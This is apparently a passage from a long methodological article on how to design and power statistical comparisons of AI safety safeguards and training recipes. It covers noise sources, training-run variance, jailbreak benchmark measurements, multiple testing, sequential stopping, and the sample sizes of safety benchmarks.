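Wang applied this method to more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of answers to questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects. Wang's first finding was that the total noise in a paired comparison is predictable. When two models have similar accuracy, the standard error of their difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For safeguard A, this rule of thumb would give a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 from the paired calculation.

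Wang explains the rule with a simple model. Two systems with the same overall accuracy $p$ have the same chance $u$ of answering a given question correctly, and $u$ varies across questions according to a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$. The difference between the systems then has no data variance at all, and its prediction variance is

$$2\,\mathrm{E}[u(1-u)] = p(1-p),$$

which is also the variance of one system's result on one random question.

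Prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. The balance depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a programming test, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while total noise barely changed.

Averaging several answers helps when most of the noise is prediction noise. Wang illustrates this with models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

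| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing reduces only data noise and averaging reduces only prediction noise, so either one alone helps moderately. When both are used, differences several times smaller become statistically significant.

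Two safeguards with the same average failure rate can still differ in ways that matter for safety. Suppose one fails 10 percent of the time on every prompt, while the other always fails on 10 percent of the prompts and never on the rest. If an attacker tries each prompt 20 times, the first safeguard will fail at least once on about 88 percent of the prompts, but the second will fail on only 10 percent. Wang makes a similar point about problems whose solutions a computer can check, where one success among many attempts is enough.

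### Reruns of safety tests

All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and Wang leaves open whether the findings apply to other kinds of test. Several safety papers report reruns, but on a much smaller scale.

In Larsen's experiments, prediction noise was concentrated in certain kinds of prompt. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers received the same label. Of the 112 requests related to copyright, 89 percent were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The balance between the two kinds of noise in a safety test therefore probably depends on how many borderline requests the test contains. A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

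*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated an automated attack with 100 prompts five times on each of six models. The share of safe responses had a standard deviation of up to 4.8 percentage points across the repetitions. Each repetition also reran the attack's search, so the search varied as well as the models' answers. The paper concludes that this variation alone could explain small discrepancies between its single-run results for identical set-ups.

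Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. When a server processes requests in different batches, it adds numbers in a different order, and the rounding differences can change a word and then everything after it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12 to 58 percent of responses were identical from run to run at temperature zero. Between 1.0 and 4.3 percent of refusal verdicts changed. Most of these changes cancelled out, but the measured gap in harm still moved by 1 to 6 points over four to eight repetitions per model.

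### Why reruns understate the uncertainty

Some researchers run a test several times and use the spread of the scores as their error bar. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for doing this. The spread contains only prediction noise, because every run uses the same questions.

If the chatbot always gave the same answer to the same prompt, A would fail on the same 30 prompts and B on the same 21 in every run. The spread between runs would be zero, but the company would learn nothing more from repeating the test about how the safeguards would do on other prompts.

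With the noise levels assumed above, the difference between the two safeguards would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across ten runs of each. Dividing by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 0.4 points for the average difference. The correct standard error for new prompts is 1.0 points, so a confidence interval based on 0.4 would be two and a half times too narrow.

If the questions in the test are the only ones of interest, data noise is irrelevant, and NIST notes that the ordinary formula then gives intervals that are too wide.

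The spread of a few total scores is a poor estimate even of prediction noise, because it uses only one number per run and ignores how the answers to each question varied. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that this estimate had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate. The question-by-question estimate assumes that chance affects each question independently, which is true when a model generates new answers but not when a team trains a new model.

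### Minor changes of set-up

Two teams that test the same model with the same attack may also make different technical choices. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against one model on 100 prompts, changing details such as the conversation format and the model's numerical precision. A careful researcher might have used any of these configurations. The attack success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and was 47 percent without one.

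Part of the 14-point range could be chance, since a rate near 77 percent measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 4 points. Repeating the test doesn't reduce the part that comes from the set-up, which is systematic error. If one paper reports 85 percent against safeguard A and another reports 71 percent against safeguard B, the safeguards could be equally good. The comparison is much more reliable if one team tests both in the same configuration.

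The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models assess 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, using several wordings of the instructions and asking for each verdict more than once. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. Differences between responses within the same category of harm accounted for 20.8 percent. Asking the same judge again about the same response contributed less than 0.5 percent.

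These shares describe the uncertainty of an average rating, not of a comparison. If the same judge rates both safeguards, its general strictness mostly cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other, but a bias against one safeguard's responses does not.

### A training run is a single observation

If A and B were safety training methods instead of finished systems, the team would need to train several models with each, because testing one model on a thousand prompts still tests only one training run.

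Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement of this effect in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 small language models, using each of 25 pretraining data recipes in three separate pretraining runs with different random seeds. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They sent each of these models 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get around refusals), repeating each prompt 20 times.

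Each model gave about 64,000 answers, so random variation in the answers had almost no effect on its average. Even so, when one model's average non-refusal rate was used to estimate the average for its recipe, the standard error was 3.44 points, almost as large as the standard deviation of 3.5 points among the recipes' averages. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4 percent of the time. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

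The data recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32 percent, and the order of examples in safety training for 19 percent. These estimates are rough (the 95 percent interval for the data recipe's share is 12 to 70 percent), but they imply that repeating only the safety training changes a model's rate of failing to refuse by about 2 percentage points. The models had only 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

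Training runs also affected which prompts succeeded. Two models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their safety training were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67 percent of pairs that shared a pretraining run and 27 percent of pairs that did not. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and the new models agreed with the original only slightly better than models from other seeds did.

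A significance test that accounts only for chance in the prompts will therefore find too many differences between recipes. Suppose recipes A and B are equally good on average, but the true failure rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team trains one model with each recipe and asks both models the same 300 prompts, ten times each. With the noise levels used earlier, the paired test would give a significant difference about 52 percent of the time. With 3,000 prompts, this would rise to 83 percent, because more prompts make it easier to detect the real difference between the two models, which comes from chance in training.

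### How much repeated safety training varies

Studies that repeat safety training on the same base model often find that results vary by up to a few points. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points in the attack success rate. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three recipes. The rate of harmful responses differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8.0 points.

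Large effects are easy to distinguish from such variation. *DACE* (2026) compared a training method of the same name with another, MAGIC, using three runs of each. On one set of jailbreak prompts, their attack success rates differed by 12.83 points, with standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.55. That gap is about 13 times its standard error. On a test of instruction following, the two methods differed by only 0.11 points, which the paper treats as noise.

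In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on data with different shares of unsafe images. For three of these shares, training with a second seed gave rates of unsafe output within 0.4 points of those from the first seed, while rates differed by up to 10 points between shares.

Some findings are much less stable. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) looked for this in 12 open models and found it consistently across seeds in only two. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, harmfulness rose after fine-tuning in every case, but the effect of temperature on the Llama models was small enough that a team that trained only one model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about it.

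Very small tests make training variation hard to measure. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained and tested the same configuration twice, and the refusal rate after an attack rose from 20 to 40 percent. The test had only ten prompts, so the change amounted to two responses, which randomness in the model's answers could easily have produced.

A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, three runs gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The paper estimates that, if 4.4 is correct, confirming its largest effect (6.3 points) would take about 11 runs per method, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points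 would take about 40.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose a team trains $R$ models with each of two recipes and collects $K$ answers from every model to the same $N$ prompts. If $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation between runs of one recipe, and $V_D$ and $V_P$ are the data and prediction variances of the difference, the standard error is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{V_D}{N} + \frac{V_P}{RNK}}.$$

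More models reduce the first and last terms, more prompts reduce the last two, and more answers per prompt reduce only the last. The formula assumes that different runs of a recipe do poorly on the same prompts, which was nearly true of repeated safety training in Chang and colleagues' experiment. If the pretraining run also varies, the formula needs another term.

The next table uses the same invented values as before, with 2 points of variation between runs.

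| Models per recipe | Prompts | Answers per prompt from each model | Answers per recipe | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 3.2 points |
| 1 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 300 | 1 | 1,500 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 300 | 1 | 3,000 | 1.3 points |

With one model per recipe, collecting ten times as many answers hardly reduces the standard error, while training five models per recipe halves it with half as many answers. Training takes more compute than testing, and most teams can't repeat the pretraining of a large model. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models of 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 GPU hours. Repeating only the safety training takes much less compute, but the result then applies only to the base model the team used.

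For two finished safeguards, the first term disappears and the choice is between prompts and answers. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ to write and check, and one more answer from each safeguard costs $c_a$ to generate and judge, the most economical number of answers per prompt is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{V_P}{V_D}\times\frac{c_p}{c_a}}.$$

In the example, if a new prompt costs ten times as much as another pair of answers, the company should collect about four answers per prompt. If it already has thousands of free, unused prompts, it should use more of them and collect one answer to each. Larsen recommends three or more answers per prompt at temperatures above zero, but the purpose there is to label each individual prompt correctly.

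The best way to divide a budget between more questions and repeated answers also depends on whether the aim is to compare two systems or to measure one. When Messing estimated accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with a fixed budget, asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a plan that prioritized covering more questions. Wang's advice to average several answers still holds for paired comparisons, because pairing makes data noise much smaller.

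Messing recommends a small pilot study to estimate each source of variance before choosing a design. In the AILuminate pilot, using three judges and three wordings of the instructions instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the average rating by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every verdict eight times would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost.

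Some teams lack the resources to repeat training. *SHARD* (2026) instead kept its trained models fixed and generated five new answers to each of 50 prompts, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace retraining. A team that only needs to choose which of its trained models to deploy can skip retraining, because it doesn't need to know which training recipe is better.

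## Calculating in advance what an experiment can detect

Before running an experiment, a team can calculate the smallest difference the experiment is likely to detect. The calculation needs only the standard error the experiment will have. Shared prompts, repeated answers and extra training runs all increase power by reducing that standard error.

### The 2.8 rule

Let $s$ be the standard error of the difference between two methods. A two-sided 5 percent test finds a difference significant when the estimate lies more than $1.96s$ from zero. If the true difference is $\delta$, the estimates scatter around $\delta$ in a bell curve, and 80 percent of them lie above $\delta - 0.84s$. For 80 percent power, this point has to coincide with the threshold for significance:

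$$\delta - 0.84s = 1.96s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = 2.80s.$$

This $\delta$ is the minimum detectable effect. A true difference of only $1.96s$ would give a significant result about half the time, because half of the estimates would fall below $1.96s$, the threshold for significance.

With 300 shared prompts, the standard error of the difference between safeguards A and B is 1.5 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 4.2 points. If B is really better by 3 points, the company has about a 50 percent chance of missing the difference. The minimum detectable effect grows with the desired power, to 3.24 standard errors for 90 percent power and 3.6 for the 95 percent that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends.

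The team also has to decide how small a difference it needs to detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends choosing the smallest difference that would change the decision and writing it down before seeing the results. If B costs more to run and the company would adopt it only for an improvement of at least 3 points, an experiment large enough to detect a 1-point improvement is larger than necessary.

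### How many prompts

Let $v$ be the variance that each prompt contributes to the difference, so that $s = \sqrt{v/n}$. Substituting this into the 2.8 rule gives the number of prompts:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}.$$

If each method gets its own prompts, $n$ is the number per method and

$$v = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B).$$

If both methods get the same prompts, $v$ depends on the share of discordant prompts, $d$. The difference is +1 or −1 on a discordant prompt and 0 on any other, so its average square is $d$. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives

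$$v = d - \delta^2.$$

For failure rates of 10 and 7 percent, the first formula gives 7.85 × 0.1551 / 0.0009, or about 1,350 prompts per method. If both methods are tested on the same prompts and their outcomes differ on 7 percent of them, the second formula gives 7.85 × 0.0691 / 0.0009, or about 600 prompts in total.

Statistical software often uses a slightly different formula for paired outcomes. SAS's *The POWER Procedure* includes one by Connor, which uses the variance $d$ to set the significance threshold, under the assumption of no difference, and $d-\delta^2$ to calculate the power. For A and B, it gives 608 prompts. Lachin (1992), in *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test*, compared several such formulas with exact power calculations and found Connor's fairly accurate, though it usually slightly overestimated the number of pairs needed.

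The share of discordant prompts has a large effect on the result.

| Discordant prompts | Minimum detectable effect with 300 shared prompts | Shared prompts needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.2 points | 340 |
| 7% | 4.2 points | 600 |
| 10% | 5.0 points | 860 |
| 15% | 6.2 points | 1,300 |

Two comparisons on the same test set can therefore have very different minimum detectable effects. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared ways of helping a model answer 200 questions about long videos. Two methods of choosing video frames disagreed on 35 questions (17.5 percent), which gives a minimum detectable effect of 8.3 points. Methods of adding evidence to the prompt disagreed on only 2.5 to 7.5 percent of questions, so a gain of 3.0 points from adding evidence was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points from choosing frames.

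The team has to estimate $d$ before the experiment, using earlier results or a pilot study. Small pilots give imprecise estimates. If 4 of 50 pilot prompts are discordant, the 95 percent Wilson interval for $d$ runs from about 3 to 19 percent, and the number of prompts needed to detect a 3-point difference could be anywhere from under 300 to over 1,600. Planning with a value of $d$ above the pilot's estimate is safer.

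A sample-size formula for comparing two methods needs to include the variance of both. An easy mistake is to take a formula that contains the variance of only one method and multiply the result by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods. Kotawala (2026) proves in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that this shortcut gives about half the correct number when the true difference is small. For A and B, it gives about 295 prompts, so the company would wrongly conclude that its 300 were enough.

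Related prompts multiply the number needed by the design effect. If the company writes five wordings of each request and the design effect is 3, it needs about 1,800 prompts, or 360 requests, to detect 3 points. Kotawala found a much larger design effect for two models whose scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro differed by 6.6 points. To detect that gap, 432 independent questions would have been enough. But the gap came mainly from particular subjects, and treating each of the 14 subjects as a group of related questions raised the number to 13,621, more than the test contains.

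### When few prompts are discordant

The formulas rely on a normal approximation, which becomes unreliable when there are few discordant prompts. With five discordant prompts that all favour the same method, McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.0625, so at least six are needed to get below 0.05.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculated what its own tests of AI agents could detect with 60 tasks per benchmark. An observed improvement had to be at least six tasks, or 10 percentage points, to be significant. The tests would have detected a true improvement of 5 points 7.9 percent of the time, and detecting it 80 percent of the time would have taken 157 tasks. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the improved agent never fails a task the original solved. The paper calls 10 points its minimum detectable effect, but under the same assumption, a true improvement of 10 points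 would have been detected only about 56 percent of the time.

*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, raised its number of prompt pairs for detecting one-sided refusals from 30 to 50 after such a calculation showed that 30 were enough to detect only flagrant bias. Even with 50 pairs, if 30 percent are discordant, the exact test has 80 percent power only when at least 84 percent of the discordant pairs go the same way. Detecting a 75 to 25 percent split takes about 30 discordant pairs. A and B had 21 discordant prompts, which split 71 to 29 percent.

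### More answers per prompt

Miller gives a version of the formula that separates data noise from prediction noise. With $K_A$ answers to each question from one model and $K_B$ from the other, the minimum detectable effect is

$$\delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the data variance of the difference, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the prediction variances of the two models. (Kotawala describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but Miller states that it assumes a paired analysis, and $\omega^2$ includes the covariance.)

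Miller's example has 198 questions, an assumed data variance of 1/9 and assumed prediction variances of 1/6. The minimum detectable effect is 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. More answers per question could not bring it below about 6.6, because there are only 198 questions.

The data variance of 1/9 comes from the arithmetic slip mentioned earlier. Miller's assumptions give 1/12, which changes the two results to 12.9 and 6.8 points. The correction also reduces the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference without prediction noise, from Miller's 969 to about 730.

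The noise levels assumed earlier for A and B were 0.024 for data and 0.045 for prediction. At those levels, collecting five answers per prompt would reduce the minimum detectable effect from 4.2 to 2.9 points. The company could then detect a 3-point difference with its existing 300 prompts, but it would have to generate and judge 1,500 answers from each safeguard. With 600 prompts, it would need only one answer per prompt, or 600 from each safeguard.

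### Language research in 2020

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) compared models on shared test sets for years without asking what differences those sets could detect. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined this for GLUE, then a standard collection of language-understanding tests, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers, and used predictions from ten strong models to estimate how often two models get the same questions right.

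For the three smallest test sets, the average improvement that papers claimed was well below the minimum detectable effect.

| Test set | Examples | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |
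| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 points | 0.97 points |

Most of the papers reported no significance test, and Card and colleagues did not have the paired results behind the published scores. They therefore used a regression on the other comparisons to predict how each one would have done on a test. They estimated that 46 percent had adequate power and that about 51 percent would have been significant.

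Other kinds of experiment had similar problems. A typical translation test of 2,000 sentences had about 75 percent power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point. In studies where people rated generated text, the most common design had 100 items and three raters per item. With the variation in ratings seen in most of the datasets examined, this design was underpowered to detect differences between methods smaller than a fifth of the rating scale.

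Card and colleagues recommend enlarging or retiring test sets that can no longer detect typical improvements. They also ask researchers to release their models or the models' individual predictions so that others can estimate the share of discordant examples before running a comparison.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power also makes the significant results less accurate. Suppose B's true advantage is 3 points, each safeguard gets its own 300 prompts, and the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points. The observed difference must then be at least 4.5 points to be significant, so every significant result in B's favour overstates the advantage by at least half. The next table gives the average over all significant results, ignoring their sign.

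| Design | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average significant difference | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 separate prompts per method | 26% | 4.5 points | 5.8 points | 1.9 times |
| 300 shared prompts | 51% | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | 1.4 times |
| 600 shared prompts | 80% | 2.1 points | 3.4 points | 1.1 times |

Gelman and Carlin (2014) call the last column the exaggeration ratio in *Beyond Power Calculations*. In their analysis, exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50 percent. When power is below about 10 percent, significant results also have a substantial chance of having the wrong sign.

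Their main example is a study of 2,972 people which found that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). The standard error was 3.3 points, while earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from this study would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time and would exaggerate the difference about eightfold on average.

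Exaggerated results lead to more studies that are too small. Suppose another company reads that B is better than A by 5.8 points and plans its own test around that figure, using separate prompts for each method. It will calculate that it needs about 300 prompts per method, but detecting the true 3-point advantage takes 1,350. Gelman and Carlin therefore advise taking the assumed effect from outside evidence, preferably a broad review of the literature, and trying a range of values. They also warn that the smallest important difference can be larger than the true one, and an experiment designed to detect that larger difference will probably miss the true effect.

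Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin on type m and type s*, later recommended these calculations to others but said he would not typically use them directly, because he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, because Gelman's original paper with Carlin recommends the calculations both before and after collecting data. The disagreement is about whether the calculations are a practical tool; selecting results for significance exaggerates estimated effects either way.

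### Power calculated from the result

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their experiment would have had if the true difference equaled the observed one. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that this "observed power" adds no information because the p-value determines it. In a two-sided normal test, p = 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50 percent, p = 0.20 to about 25 percent, and p = 0.50 to about 10 percent.

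For example, the ordinary test for A and B has 26 percent power. This figure is useful for planning another experiment in which the true difference might be 3 points, but it adds no information about the completed test beyond p = 0.19.

Hoenig and Heisey point out that, of two non-significant results, the one with the higher observed power has the lower p-value, and so provides stronger evidence that a difference exists. This contradicts some researchers' argument that a non-significant result with high observed power is good evidence that there is no difference.

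A minimum detectable effect is also easy to misuse after the experiment, as an upper bound on the true effect. Suppose the company uses McNemar's exact test and gets p = 0.078. It would be wrong to conclude that B's advantage must be below 4.2 points because the experiment would probably have detected anything larger. The paired 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 6 points, so an advantage of 5 points is still compatible with the data. The minimum detectable effect describes the design and doesn't take account of the observed results, as the confidence interval does.

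To claim that A and B are practically equal, the company needs an equivalence test. In the version that Hoenig and Heisey describe, the whole 90 percent confidence interval has to lie within a preset margin on either side of zero. Here the interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5 points, so the company could not claim equivalence even with a margin of 5 points.

Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts the criticism for a single test but argues that people wrongly cite it as ruling out every use of observed effect sizes in power calculations.

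### Testing many methods, models and attacks

A power calculation for one comparison no longer applies if the team makes 20 and reports whichever are significant. Suppose the company compares safeguards A and B on five models under four attacks, and the two are equally good in every case. If the 20 tests are independent and each uses a 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. Reusing the same prompts makes the tests related, which usually lowers this figure but leaves it far above 5 percent.

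The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 needs p ≤ 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent, whether or not the tests are related. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with more power. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, then 0.05/18 and so on, stops at the first one above its threshold, and counts all the earlier ones as significant.

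The power calculation has to use the stricter threshold. With Bonferroni's 0.0025, the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.80 to 3.86 standard errors. With 300 shared prompts, this is an increase from 4.2 to 5.9 points, and detecting a 3-point effect takes about 1,150 prompts instead of 600. Kotawala calculates that making 40 comparisons requires 2.11 times as many questions as making one.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power more when a study compares every model with every other. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) ranked 37 language models on how well they imitate survey respondents. With 100 paired observations, its minimum detectable effect for a single comparison was 0.28 standard deviations. After a Holm–Bonferroni correction for all the pairs, the minimum rose to 0.48, and detecting an effect of 0.28 would take almost three times as many observations.

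Teams that want to screen many methods can use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which is a weaker guarantee but reduces power less. A team with one main question can name in advance the comparison that addresses it and treat the rest as exploratory.

### Stopping when the result looks good

If the company tests 60 prompts at a time, checks the p-value after each batch and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05, it gives chance five opportunities to produce a significant result. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) lists the false positive rates for equally spaced checks, each with a nominal rate of 5 percent:

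| Number of checks | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Someone who keeps adding data and checking indefinitely is certain to find a significant difference. Checking early, when there are only a few results, can raise the false positive rate more than the table suggests. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), five checks of success-or-failure data, after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 observations, gave a false positive rate of 16.5 percent.

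Medical researchers have a standard remedy, the group sequential design, which fixes the number of checks in advance and uses stricter thresholds. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes two common rules. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every check, about p = 0.016 if there are five. With the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the threshold for five checks starts at about p = 0.000005 and rises to 0.041. Because the final threshold is close to the usual 0.05, this design needs little extra data. Calculations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* show that one early O'Brien–Fleming check raised the maximum sample from 500 per group to between 502 and 519, depending on the reasons for which the trial could stop.

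Teams that can't fix the number of checks in advance can use an e-process, a running measure of evidence against "no difference" that starts at 1. It behaves like the money of a gambler who bets against that hypothesis at fair odds. If there is no difference, the chance that the measure ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however often anyone looks, so the team can stop and report a difference as soon as it does. In the same simulation, an e-process had a false positive rate of 3.1 percent. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to produce confidence intervals for a language model's average error that remain valid whenever the evaluation stops.

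Continuous checking requires more data than a group sequential design. For the MMLU-Pro comparisons, Kotawala found that it multiplied the required number of questions by 2.15. One pair of models differed by 1.88 points, with p = 0.000058 in an ordinary exact test, but the result did not reach the threshold for continuous checking.

A team that only wants a precise estimate can stop when its interval is narrow enough, whichever method is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) develops Bayesian rules of this kind. They require the questions to be in random order, because a test that starts with its easiest prompts would give a misleading early estimate. The rules are valid for the Bayesian estimate, but they do not by themselves guarantee a 5 percent false positive rate.

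### Power by simulation

Many designs have no simple power formula. Card and colleagues describe a general procedure, which is to invent a world in which the difference is real, run the planned experiment in it thousands of times on a computer, and count how often the planned test detects the difference. For the company's 300 shared prompts, it works like this:

1. Assume the true rates. Only A fails on 5 percent of prompts, only B fails on 2 percent, and the outcomes are the same on the other 93 percent.
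2. Draw 300 outcomes at random with these probabilities.
3. Run the test planned for the real data, and record whether it finds B significantly better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times. The share of rounds in which it does is the power.

Power is about 42 percent with McNemar's exact test, while the formula gives about 50 percent. The formula doesn't account for the exact test being conservative when there are few discordant prompts. Similarly, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the exact test had considerably less power than the mid-p test.

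The same approach can handle related prompts, several trained models per method, or an attack that counts as successful if any of 20 tries gets through. The team changes step 2 to generate data with those features and step 3 to match the planned analysis. If the simulation leaves out a source of variation, the experiment will look more powerful than it is. To simulate human ratings, Card and colleagues had to estimate seven quantities, including how much raters differ in strictness and in how strongly they favour one model. Treating all raters as identical might have overstated the power.

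When item-by-item results from a similar test exist, the team can resample those instead of inventing probabilities. Kotawala did this for three pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The paired formula gave the sample size needed for 80 percent power, and Kotawala drew 1,000 samples of that size. The difference between the models was significant by McNemar's test in 80 to 83 percent of them.

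## Audits of safety benchmarks: common harms and rare ones

A team that tests on a public benchmark has to accept the benchmark's sample size. Kaur calculated what eight evaluation suites could detect, using only the number of items in each and without running any models. For each suite and harm rate, Kaur ran 8,000 rounds of simulation to estimate the power to distinguish a system that responds harmfully at that rate from one that does so at half the rate.

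The table shows the power of four of the suites when harm falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

| Suite | Items | Content | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Safe prompts that look harmful | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | Harmful requests | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful requests | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | Multiple-choice questions about safety | 59.3% |

These figures are for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and so has more power. With the usual two-sided test, the formula for separate samples gives power of about 10 percent for the smallest suite and 47 percent for the largest. Reaching 80 percent power takes about 3,679 prompts per system in a one-sided test and 4,670 in a two-sided one.

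Detecting a reduction in common harms takes far fewer prompts than detecting one in rare harms. Four of the eight suites have adequate power to detect a drop from 8 to 4 percent. AdvBench has enough prompts for the one-sided test, but its power is just under 80 percent in a two-sided test, which requires about 550 prompts.

Kaur's simulation uses a separate sample for each system, but a team would normally send both systems the same prompts. Pairing could greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, where every prompt that gets past the safer system also gets past the other one, detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent still takes about 1,560 shared prompts, three times as many as AdvBench contains.

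### Where the harm rates come from

The harm rates in the audit are assumptions. Kaur takes the 8 percent rate from a 2022 study of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), cites no particular source for the 1 percent rate, and acknowledges that there are few published estimates for the strongest models.

A harm rate also depends on which judge scores the responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, scored the responses to each of five benchmarks' prompts with the judges and instructions of all five. They tested 13 open models, three of which had their refusal behaviour removed. On the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the average unsafe rate for the same responses was 97 percent with that benchmark's own scorer, about 45 percent with StrongREJECT's and about 12 percent with JailbreakBench's.

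The choice of scorer therefore changes the power calculation too. Detecting a halving of the harm rate takes about 350 prompts per system if the rate starts at 12 percent, but about 65 if it starts at 45 percent. To work out how many prompts it needs, a team has to use a harm rate measured with the scorer it plans to use.

The suites in the audit also measure different things. Both ends of the range from 14.9 to 59.3 percent come from suites that don't measure compliance with harmful requests. XSTest's safe prompts measure how often a system refuses when it should answer, and SafetyBench tests knowledge. The 2,100 SafetyBench questions are a Chinese subset that excludes items with highly sensitive keywords. Kaur puts all eight suites on one scale because people cite all of them to support the same kind of claim, that a model is safe to deploy.

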